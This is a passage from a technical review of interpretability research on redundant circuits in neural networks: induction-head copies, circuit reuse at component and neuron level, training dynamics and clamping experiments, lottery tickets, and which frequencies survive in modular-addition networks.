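The value is near 1 if the edges help everywhere and near 0 if they are specialised. In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, so transfer was 97%. Across the five models, transfer ranged from 81% to 97%. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest, which was poor at the task.

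The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band worked no better.

These results depend on testing individual edges. Many studies use a looser, source-level test, which keeps all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes three, the source-level test keeps all 100 instead of just those three. In the largest model, the core alone had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level, and the source-level test raised this by 0.85. Source-level testing can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete, which hides how much the circuits differ.

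High transfer would mean little if the method could never detect specialisation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention and recall on MLPs. In the same analysis, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer of −0.06. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, transfer between frequency bands was again high, at 94% to 99%.

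The size of the effect depends on the type of ablation. Transfer in the largest model fell to 66% when averages replaced the removed signals, though the gains were small and the difference between them was not statistically significant. ACDC also keeps or removes an edge at every position at once, which may make transfer look better than it is.

The circuits from each model are overlapping selections from the same network, not separate copies of a mechanism. In the largest model, the core contained all 25 heads with the usual induction pattern of attention. This is evidence against the explanation that the model has so many of these heads because some serve rare tokens and others common ones. It doesn't contradict the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, because every prompt repeated five tokens in a row, so both kinds of head would have been active throughout.

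### Two circuits with almost no shared edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the indirect-object task, penalising the search for reusing edges. They found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. Each circuit produced the right name every time with all other edges switched off. Over 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues, by contrast, found a substantial shared core.

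The teams disagree partly because they set different standards for what a circuit must reproduce. ACDC is designed to preserve the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, whereas Chen and colleagues required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one. They compared the two standards using another search method, and the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges when circuits had to match the full predictions, but 6.4% when they only had to get the task right.

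A circuit can pass the easier test without doing what the model normally does. Chen and colleagues found one with just three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. In the intact model, head 10.7 lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. The tiny circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so it probably attends to all positions about equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name more than the score of the name that occurs once. That is enough to pass the test, but the tiny circuit is a shortcut rather than a second copy of the full circuit.

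The two larger circuits don't behave like independent copies either. Removing the first leaves about 93% of the second's edges and the rest of the model intact, but accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when everything else is switched off. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, which made this drop more likely. Each circuit can do the task alone, but this doesn't show that the model contains two working copies.

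### Whole components and single neurons

Whether a model seems to use the same parts or different ones also depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contained the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They then calculated

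reuse = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|,

which is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the common set.

Under a scoring method called EAP-IG, the median share of a prompt's circuit that was reused was 88.6% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons within the MLPs. A second method, RelP, gave 78.4% and 4.5%. At the EAP-IG rates, a prompt's circuit in a model with 234 components has about 23 components, and about 20 of them would belong to the common set. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the circuit has about 22,900 neurons, and only about 900 of them would belong to the common set.

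Even when a model reuses most of its components across prompts, it can use them in different ways, because a single MLP contains thousands of neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs. The component circuits were also not specific to a task. Under EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29.4 points.

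The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. Different neurons might do the same job on different prompts, which would make some of them copies. They might also handle details of each prompt, such as the particular numbers in an addition problem, or the scores might be noisy. A transfer test like Bayat Makou and colleagues' could help separate these possibilities, but Li and Subramani did not run one. When they used sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, reuse was only slightly higher.

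The scoring methods also identify different parts as important. Their scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, measured as shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit. Under EAP-IG alone, the component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The gap between components and neurons appears under both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any particular list of parts.

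The right level of detail for comparing copies depends on the question. Heads and neurons are natural units for explaining how training produces copies, because they are the interchangeable parts of a layer. But one head can do several jobs. Kissane and colleagues found that head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small both copies digits and completes web addresses. Another head could duplicate its digit copying without helping to complete web addresses. A claim that two heads are copies therefore has to specify the job and the inputs.

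### What would demonstrate true duplication

If two heads are true duplicates for a certain job, they should attend to the same positions and have the same effect on the output across the whole range of inputs for that job. For induction, that range would include short and long matches, and both nonsense and ordinary text.

If the heads are in the same layer, the researcher could then overwrite b's weights with a's. If the heads are true duplicates, the model's predictions on the job should not change. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 would probably fail this test, because two copies of 5.1 would miss many short matches and two copies of 5.5 would respond too strongly to them. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, so the researcher would first have to learn a translation between the layers and check that the translation wasn't doing the job itself.

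Another test is to remove one of the heads. If two identical heads in the same layer, a and b, are both active and each outputs v, together they add 2v. Removing a leaves v, and doubling b's output should restore 2v on every input. If doubling b works for long matches but not for short ones, the heads are duplicates only for long matches. If b is instead a dormant backup, it should take over a's job when a is removed, and the model should fail at that job when both are removed. The researcher would also have to rule out other effects that could compensate for the removal, such as rescaling or later MLPs no longer cancelling the removed head's output.

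To show that a model contains two whole circuits for one job, a researcher would have to disable each in turn while the rest of the model keeps running. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish that a model has independent pathways, because that would require targeted ablation of several circuits. The tests would also need a control like theirs, with parts already known to do different jobs, to show that they can detect a difference.

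## Do copies form together, and can one do the work alone?

Researchers can't determine how a network's copies arose by studying its behaviour after training, so they have to intervene during training. A head that can find the solution separately should still do so when the other copies are absent. If copies come from shared training dynamics, removing some should change how the others develop, and both can be true of the same network.

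### One head against eight

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two images again. The network has to output the label that followed that image. The labels are random in every sequence, so memorising the characters doesn't help. The network can solve the task with a previous-token head in the first layer, which records the image before each label, and an induction head in the second. With 50 characters and five labels, the training set had 78,400 different sequences.

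Accuracy first stalled at 50% because the network had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence but not how to tell which was right. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's induction strength, which is its attention to the right label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight heads developed some induction strength, but head 3 developed it first and ended up the strongest.

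The researchers then switched off heads in the trained network. Removing any single head other than head 3 made almost no difference, and removing head 3 lowered accuracy only to about 98%. These single removals understate what the other heads can do. When the researchers kept one head and removed the other seven, head 3 reached about 98% and head 2 reached 75%. The stronger a head's induction, the better it generally did alone. Restoring the heads one by one, in order of strength, lowered the loss at each step, even when head 3 stayed off. The heads therefore add to a common output, and the seven weaker ones can together replace the strongest, a redundancy that also arose without dropout.

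Singh and colleagues next trained networks from the same initial weights, each with only one second-layer head active throughout training. Each of the eight heads learned to solve the task almost perfectly on its own, but the sudden drop in loss came later than when all eight were active.

This is the best evidence that separate discovery is possible within one network, since an absent head can't affect the training of the one that remains. The evidence is limited because every run kept the whole first layer, so each head had to learn only the second half of the circuit. The task also rewards only induction, whereas a head in a language model could reduce the loss in many other ways and might never become an induction head.

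The result also suggests that the task doesn't need several copies, since one head eventually does as well as eight. The measured benefit of the other heads is faster learning, which can't have caused them to form.

### Shared previous-token heads

Three first-layer heads (1, 2 and 5) attended to the previous token. Removing them one at a time suggested only head 2 mattered much, but redundancy could have hidden the role of the other two. Singh and colleagues therefore left one head active in each layer and tested every pair. They gave the second-layer head its usual information to copy, so the first-layer head only had to help it find the right label.

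First-layer head 2 supported second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3, first-layer head 5 supported second-layer heads 1 and 3, and first-layer head 1 supported only second-layer head 3. The best pair, first-layer head 2 with second-layer head 3, reached 90%. Several induction heads therefore use the same previous-token head, and the two strongest can each use more than one, so the network doesn't contain eight complete, separate circuits. In GPT-2 Small, head 4.11 similarly serves all five induction heads.

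This small network did not learn quite the textbook circuit, since the remaining five first-layer heads mostly changed what the second layer copied. When the researchers held the second layer's attention fixed and removed these five, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, found a less even division of work among heads. They trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer on character sequences in which some pairs changed from one sequence to the next. One first-layer head did most of the previous-token step, while all four second-layer heads shared the induction step. The evidence is a set of attention maps from one model, so it doesn't show how much each head contributed to the output.

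Experiments by Bietti and colleagues with one head per layer suggest why several heads in the second layer might learn to copy. The second layer's output matrix, which turns an attended token into a prediction, has to learn before the attention does. It can learn while attention is still nearly uniform, because the right answer is always somewhere in the sequence. With four heads, all four would receive similar updates then, so they could all start learning to copy. They would already have started by the time the previous-token step becomes easier to learn, which happens once the second layer can use it. This explanation is a conjecture, because Bietti and colleagues did not analyse training with several heads.

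### Three parts and a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out why the loss falls so abruptly. They fixed some of the network's activations at ideal values throughout training, so the network had to learn only the rest. These runs used a single second-layer head, head 3.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
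| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact: the first-layer step, the matching of the current image to the right label, and the copying of that label. None of them lowers the loss much without the others. Adding more characters to the data made matching slower to learn, while adding more labels slowed copying.

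A toy model shows how such an interaction delays learning. Singh and colleagues represent the subcircuits as three vectors that the model multiplies together. In the simplest case these are single numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)² and da/dt = (1 − abc)bc,

with matching equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.01, then bc is only 0.0001, so a barely moves, and the same is true of b and c. The product takes about 99 units of time to reach one half. If c is 1 from the start, this takes 4.6 units, and if b and c are both 1, it takes 0.7. The delay comes from a saddle at the point where all three are zero.

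Extending the toy model to several heads suggests why eight learn faster than one. Let the heads share the first-layer part a, and give head k its own matching part bₖ and copying part cₖ. With e for the remaining error,

e = 1 − a Σₖ bₖcₖ

da/dt = e Σₖ bₖcₖ, dbₖ/dt = e a cₖ, dcₖ/dt = e a bₖ.

With eight heads and all values starting at 0.01, the output reaches one half after about 45 units instead of 99, because all eight heads drive the growth of a. If bₖ and cₖ start equal, every head grows at the same relative rate. The heads therefore appear together, and a head whose bₖ and cₖ start twice as large as another's ends up contributing four times as much. Singh and colleagues did not study this version, but it reproduces two of their results, faster learning and unequal contributions.

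Theory also supports the finding that one head is enough. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified two-layer model with one head per layer, starting from zero weights. They prove that training can change only 19 combinations of its weights. In experiments, just three of these grow large: one for attending to the previous item, one for matching and one for output. Training only those three gives almost the same loss curve as full training. The researchers also prove that the three emerge in a fixed order.

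Interaction may not be the only reason for the sudden drop. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the previous-token step on its own, in one head. With ordinary softmax attention, the best solution jumps from attending to everything equally to attending to the previous token once there are about 300 training examples. This jump occurs as the amount of data grows, not during a single training run, so it doesn't directly contradict the clamping results. But Singh and colleagues never clamped the network so that only the first-layer step was left to learn, so they did not show that this step is smooth by itself.

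### Do the heads race?

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, and it was also the first to emerge when all eight heads trained together. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may compete to reduce the loss, with the fastest head removing the largest share of the error before none is left. In five networks with different initial weights, heads that learned quickly alone tended to become stronger in the full network, but the relationship was loose.

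Head 1 was the third slowest head when trained alone but the second to emerge in the full network, so the other heads must have changed its timing. When the researchers trained head 3 with just one other head, the loss fell almost as early as with all eight. The results from these pairs still didn't predict the order in which the heads emerged in the full network.

Later heads do not seem to learn to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. On its own, head 3 gave the wrong answer on 1,553 of the training sequences. If the other heads specialised in these, they should do better on them than on the rest, but head 5 got 56% of them right, compared with 65% overall. The general pattern suggests that these sequences were simply hard.

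Singh and colleagues gave every head perfect attention, so that only copying errors remained, and found some support for the idea that other heads correct head 3's mistakes. Head 3 made more of its mistakes on two of the five labels, which heads 1 and 5 almost never got wrong. But head 3 failed on only 58 sequences in this test, and only head 1 looked promising as a corrector on them. The researchers leave the question open.

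Separate discovery explains why every head in this experiment can learn the task without the others. Shared training dynamics are needed to explain when the heads emerge in joint training and how much each ends up contributing, because the heads depend on the same first layer and learn from the same remaining error.

### When induction heads appear in language models

In the language models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In-context learning improved over the same period, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, where it stayed. The loss curve also had a visible bump. All but a few small models saw the same text in the same order, so their similar timing isn't independent evidence.

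Olsson and colleagues also changed the timing. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. They let head h mix each key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = σ(αₕ)kⱼ + (1 − σ(αₕ))kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets αₕ, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This makes the previous token available without a previous-token head, much as Singh and colleagues' clamp does. One-layer models then gained the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that ablating a finished model shows only what the model needs at that moment. Changing when the circuit can form is better evidence that its formation causes the improvement.

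The window also moves with the training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training tokens N at which induction heads emerge to the batch size B, in sequences, and the context length C, in tokens:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

For contexts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 407 million with a batch size of 512. The larger batch size still takes fewer updates, roughly 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. The timing varied little in the six settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds.

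Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect on when induction heads emerged. Larger models have many more heads, and eight heads learn faster than one, but in Singh and colleagues' network two were almost as fast as eight. Extra heads may therefore add little speed after the first few. Aoyama and colleagues also dated emergence by the strongest head in each model, so their formula predicts when the first induction head appears, not whether the others appear at the same time.

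The same training signal can affect a network differently at different times. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained copies of a small model with the same initialization and data order, but gave extra weight at different times to tokens that induction can predict. Doing this early delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming, while doing it later, for example between steps 4,000 and 4,500, made them form sooner. A head apparently can't benefit from the signal until other parts of the network are ready.

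Simultaneous appearance is weak evidence that induction heads interact. Heads in distant layers could each form independently and still appear together, because none of them can form until the previous-token heads they all rely on have formed.

### Heads that later diverge

Another way to follow copies is to measure how complex each head becomes. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this in two-layer, attention-only language models. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of one head's weights that change the loss by less than t, with the rest of the network fixed. The coefficient is

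λ = −log₂[V(t/2)/V(t)] as t approaches zero.

Suppose a head has two weights, and changing them by x and y from their trained values raises the loss by x² + y². The changes that raise the loss by at most t form a disc whose area is proportional to t, so halving t halves the area, and λ is 1. If only x affects the loss, halving t shrinks the region by a factor of √2, and λ is ½. A low λ means that many changes to the head don't raise the loss.

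The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first and then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, such as induction or attending to the previous token. The early similarity is weak evidence of shared dynamics, because no head had learned much by then.

The model's two induction heads are copies on the standard test, and they ended with almost the same coefficient on ordinary training text. On computer code, however, one had a clearly higher coefficient. Ablating that head did the most damage on text with punctuation and special characters, which confirmed the difference. The two heads also began to contribute to in-context learning at different times.

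The coefficient measures complexity, not function, so two heads with equal values could do different jobs. The estimate also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

Some heads stop being induction heads altogether. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this output while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. To find these heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

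Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by induction score in 12 trained models. The two groups were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven of the models. But function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of heads, and checkpoints from seven Pythia models suggest a reason. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads first had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads, and these scores then fell. They found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

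A trained model may therefore have had more induction heads early in training than it has at the end. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another explanation is that these heads perform several jobs, so their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. The evidence against this second explanation is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still substantially impairs learning from examples. The stepping-stone explanation is also incomplete, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

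Redundancy might make the change possible, since a head can change function with little effect on the model's performance if the remaining induction heads still do what it did. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest but did not do.

### Evidence from larger models

Singh and colleagues' main ablation result has a rough parallel in larger models. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that switching off one induction head barely affects a language model's ability to recognise patterns, while switching off more than three effectively removes it. Some of that loss may be general damage to the model, because switching off more heads also produced broken output.

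Larger models also have many previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found eight or nine in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. In Pythia, switching them all off reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did no harm. In OLMoE, removing randomly chosen heads caused most of the drop seen when the previous-token heads were removed. The intact models scored below 5%, so there was little room to measure an effect. Removing the heads as a group also can't show which induction heads each one serves.

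These experiments test models that have already been trained. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model with only one head able to perform induction, which was the more informative part of Singh and colleagues' work. Their network had all its candidate heads in one layer, so it can't be used to test whether heads at different depths speed each other up, or what happens when MLPs or other circuits compete to do the same job. The closest substitute is in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, where models with a built-in copying head developed far fewer induction heads of their own. This is consistent with heads competing during training, so that those that learn early leave less for the others to learn.

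Transplants between models give a larger-scale version of clamping. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, took parts from a trained 12-layer language model with 127 million parameters, put them into a model with random weights, and trained it on 30 million words. They compared its head start with the one that came from transplanting everything except the vocabulary-specific layers:

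| Parts transplanted | Share of the full head start |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |

Transplanting the induction heads helped the new model little more than transplanting random heads, unless the previous-token heads were transplanted too. The previous-token heads helped even on their own, presumably because the new model could then form its own induction heads more quickly. This supports the idea that copies of the induction head appear together because they all depend on the same first step. But Fittschen and colleagues transplanted the four induction heads only as a group, so it is unknown whether one would have been enough.

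## How much the initial weights decide

In the network Singh and colleagues trained, each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but one emerged first and ended up the strongest. All eight had the same structure and were trained on the same data, so the differences between them must come from their initial weights. The effect of an initial advantage depends on how a network's components strengthen during training.

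As an illustration, suppose that two parts have weights u and v, which start at 0.02 and 0.01. Their contributions must add up to 1, and the weights follow gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps) on half the squared error. If each part contributes the square of its weight, the remaining error is e = 1 − u² − v², and

du/dt = 2eu and dv/dt = 2ev.

Both weights grow at the same relative rate, 2e, so u stays twice as large as v. Training ends when u² + v² = 1. Substituting u = 2v gives 5v² = 1, so the parts contribute 0.8 and 0.2, and both remain.

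If each part contributes the cube of its weight instead, the remaining error is e = 1 − u³ − v³, and

du/dt = 3eu² and dv/dt = 3ev².

Now the larger weight also grows faster in relative terms. The reciprocal 1/u changes at the rate −(du/dt)/u² = −3e, and so does 1/v, so the difference 1/v − 1/u keeps its initial value of 100 − 50 = 50. When training ends, u is almost 1, so 1/v is about 51. The smaller part then contributes 1/51³, or about 0.0000075, and the larger part contributes nearly all of the total.

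The power is the number of quantities that must grow before a part can contribute. In the toy model of several induction heads described earlier, the heads shared one first-layer part, but each needed its own matching and copying parts, so squares apply. If each head also needed its own previous-token head, cubes would apply. Sharing a previous-token head may therefore be one reason models keep several induction heads.

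With cubes, the size of the initial weights matters too. Weights that start at 0.02 and 0.0199 end with shares of about 64% and 36%. If both start at a tenth of those values, the shares are about 98% and 2%, because the larger weight has more time to pull ahead. Small initial weights make the neurons of a layer condense into copies, but in this case they leave one weight with nearly the whole share.

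Whether copies form is a separate question from which parts become copies. In this example, the power mostly determines whether both parts survive, and the initial weights determine which one ends up larger.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The best-known proposal about initial weights is the lottery ticket hypothesis, from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). It holds that a large network with random initial weights contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy in at most as many training steps. The usual way to find one, as described in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), is to train the full network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and train again, often for several rounds.

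Later work gives stronger evidence that good subnetworks exist than that their exact initial weights matter. Some of these subnetworks need no training. For example, a Wide ResNet-50 image classifier with random weights contains a subnetwork that performs as well on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists proofs that winning tickets exist in several kinds of network, including convolutional ones.

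But the advantage of the original initial weights depends on how researchers train the network. According to *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021), tickets appeared in small networks at a learning rate of about 0.01. At 0.1, resetting the weights to their original values worked no better than drawing new random ones. In deeper networks, researchers had to reset the weights to values from early in training instead of the initial ones. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) still calls the idea a hypothesis with substantial but not universal support. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that identifying tickets before training is very difficult.

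Finding a winning ticket shows that one subnetwork is enough for the job, but not how many others would also have been enough, or what happens to them when the whole network trains together. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many workable subnetworks for reinforcement learning, and that a large enough random selection of parameters reliably includes one. Because these models have already been trained, the result reveals little about their initial weights. In earlier tests on images, random subnetworks did worse than winning tickets.

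### Three possible induction circuits

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a case in which several circuits could do the same job. They trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Each sequence contained four pairs of tokens, followed by the opening token of one of the pairs, and the model had to predict its partner. An induction circuit can use heads in any two of the layers, so the model can build it in three ways:

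| Circuit | Looking back one position | Matching the token | Reading out the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α, in layer 1 | β, in layer 2 | γ, from layer 2 |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α, in layer 1 | β′, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′, in layer 2 | β″, in layer 3 | γ′, from layer 3 |

The researchers gave β and β″ random starting strengths between 0 and 0.6 and set the other five units to zero. They repeated this with several thousand seeds. After each run, they tested each circuit alone by keeping only its three units, and counted the circuit with the lowest error as the winner.

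Whether a circuit wins can depend on the initial size of units outside it. The simplest prediction, that a circuit wins if its own units start large, works for the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which tends to win when β″ starts large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 is more likely to win when β starts large, even though it doesn't use β. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs both β and β″ to start large, even though β″ is part of a competing circuit.

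The boundaries between winners help explain this. Small changes in the starting strengths can switch the winner from the circuit in layers 2 and 3 to either of the others, or back. The boundary between the two circuits that start in layer 1 is blurred. Musat and colleagues argue that these two cooperate because they share α and match in different layers. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it needs the layer 2 head to look back one position instead of matching, and the layer 3 head to match using information from layer 2 instead of layer 1.

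On this account, a large β″ can help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3. The training curves of 12 seeds appear to support this explanation, but it remains tentative. Two circuits that share a unit don't necessarily cooperate. The circuits in layers 1 and 3 and in layers 2 and 3 both use γ′, yet the boundary between them is sharp, probably because they need the layer 3 head to do conflicting things.

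The result depends on strong assumptions. Musat and colleagues prove that if a model starts in a small set of interpretable directions, training keeps it there. On the data side, the proof requires that:

- tokens are interchangeable apart from fixed pairings;
- blocks of tokens appear at random positions;
- rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence.

It requires orthogonal embeddings and treats each head's query and key weights as one trainable matrix. Each head also writes its output through a fixed matrix into a separate part of the residual stream.

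For the contest between circuits, the researchers further restricted training to the seven units in the table by undoing any other change after every step, so no other solution could win. The model had only one head per layer, so it couldn't form copies within a layer. Because each run has a single winner, the results don't show how often two circuits survived together, which seems most likely where the boundary is blurred.

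The data can matter more than the starting weights. In a two-layer version, the model could also memorise which tokens usually go together. Once it had done so, the induction circuit received only a fraction

r + (1 − r)q

of the gradient it would otherwise have received, where r is the share of questions about rare tokens and q is the share of the remaining questions whose answer breaks the usual pairing. With r = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the fraction is 0.28, which delays the induction circuit. If every question followed the usual pairings, the fraction would be almost zero, and the model would have little reason to develop an induction circuit from any initial weights.

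Heads are easier to identify from their final weights. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, calculates how much a trained head's attention scores can change with the distance between tokens. Induction heads have low values, and the rank correlation between this value and the usual induction score is between −0.55 and −0.74 in four language models. Bento did not test whether the initial weights already predict which heads will specialize.

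### Which frequencies survive

Modular addition, the clock arithmetic described earlier, has many interchangeable solutions, each using a different frequency of rotation. Addition modulo 59 has 29 possible frequencies. A random embedding contains all of them at similar strengths, but *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that only three to five usually remain after training.

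The researchers took ten random embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, varying the network's other initial weights and the choice of training data. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the initial strength of individual frequencies. A frequency that started much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one that started much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that initial strength helps cause survival.

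Initial strength doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive, though. In another test, the researchers made two frequencies strong and set the rest close to zero. The strongest always survived, but sometimes a frequency that had started near zero grew and replaced the second strongest.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a frequency would survive from its strength and growth after four training steps, and it was right 83.8% of the time. If 4 of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will survive is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is informative only if the test set contained a larger share of survivors.

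On this task, the initial weights influence which frequencies survive, but the number that survive depends largely on the task itself, the size of the embedding and the weight decay. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a trained network, it could no longer add. With two frequencies left, the error was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. More frequencies survived as they increased the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived, but the network failed to generalise.

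He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how one frequency gets ahead within a single neuron. For each frequency, let a be its strength in the neuron's input weights, b its strength in the output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. With a quadratic activation function and small initial weights,

da/dt ≈ 2p·a·b·cos D and db/dt ≈ p·a²·cos D,

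where p is the modulus. At this stage the frequencies don't interact, so the contest is a race in which each one grows independently. The mismatch D also shrinks during training. A frequency that starts with a small mismatch grows sooner, and one that is already strong grows faster.

This growth resembles the illustration with cubes. If D is zero and a = √2·b, then db/dt = 2p·b², so 1/b falls at a constant rate. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron start with b at 0.02 and 0.01. By the time the stronger one reaches 0.2, its 1/b has fallen by 45, from 50 to 5. The weaker one's 1/b has fallen from 100 to 55, so its b is only 0.018, and the ratio between them has grown from two to eleven. He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate.

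Frequencies compete separately within each neuron, so different neurons in a layer end up with different frequencies. In a network with 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, each neuron ended up with one of 11 frequencies, and all 11 appeared. If each neuron were equally likely to end up with any of the 11, independently of the others, each frequency would have about 47 neurons on average, and the chance that a particular frequency would be missing would be (10/11)⁵¹², or about 6 × 10⁻²². The initial weights determine which neurons carry a given frequency, but with this many neurons, at least one almost certainly will.

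Neurons with the same frequency differ in phase, so they are not exact copies, and these differences cancel out errors when the network adds their outputs. In Ding and colleagues' networks, by contrast, most frequencies disappeared, probably because all the neurons there read the numbers through one shared embedding and training used strong weight decay.

### How many neurons share the work

The same initial weights can also lead to very different amounts of redundancy. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and calculated the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer:

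(Σⱼ cⱼ)² / Σⱼ cⱼ²,

where cⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weights. Two neurons with lengths of 0.8 and 0.2 would count as 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

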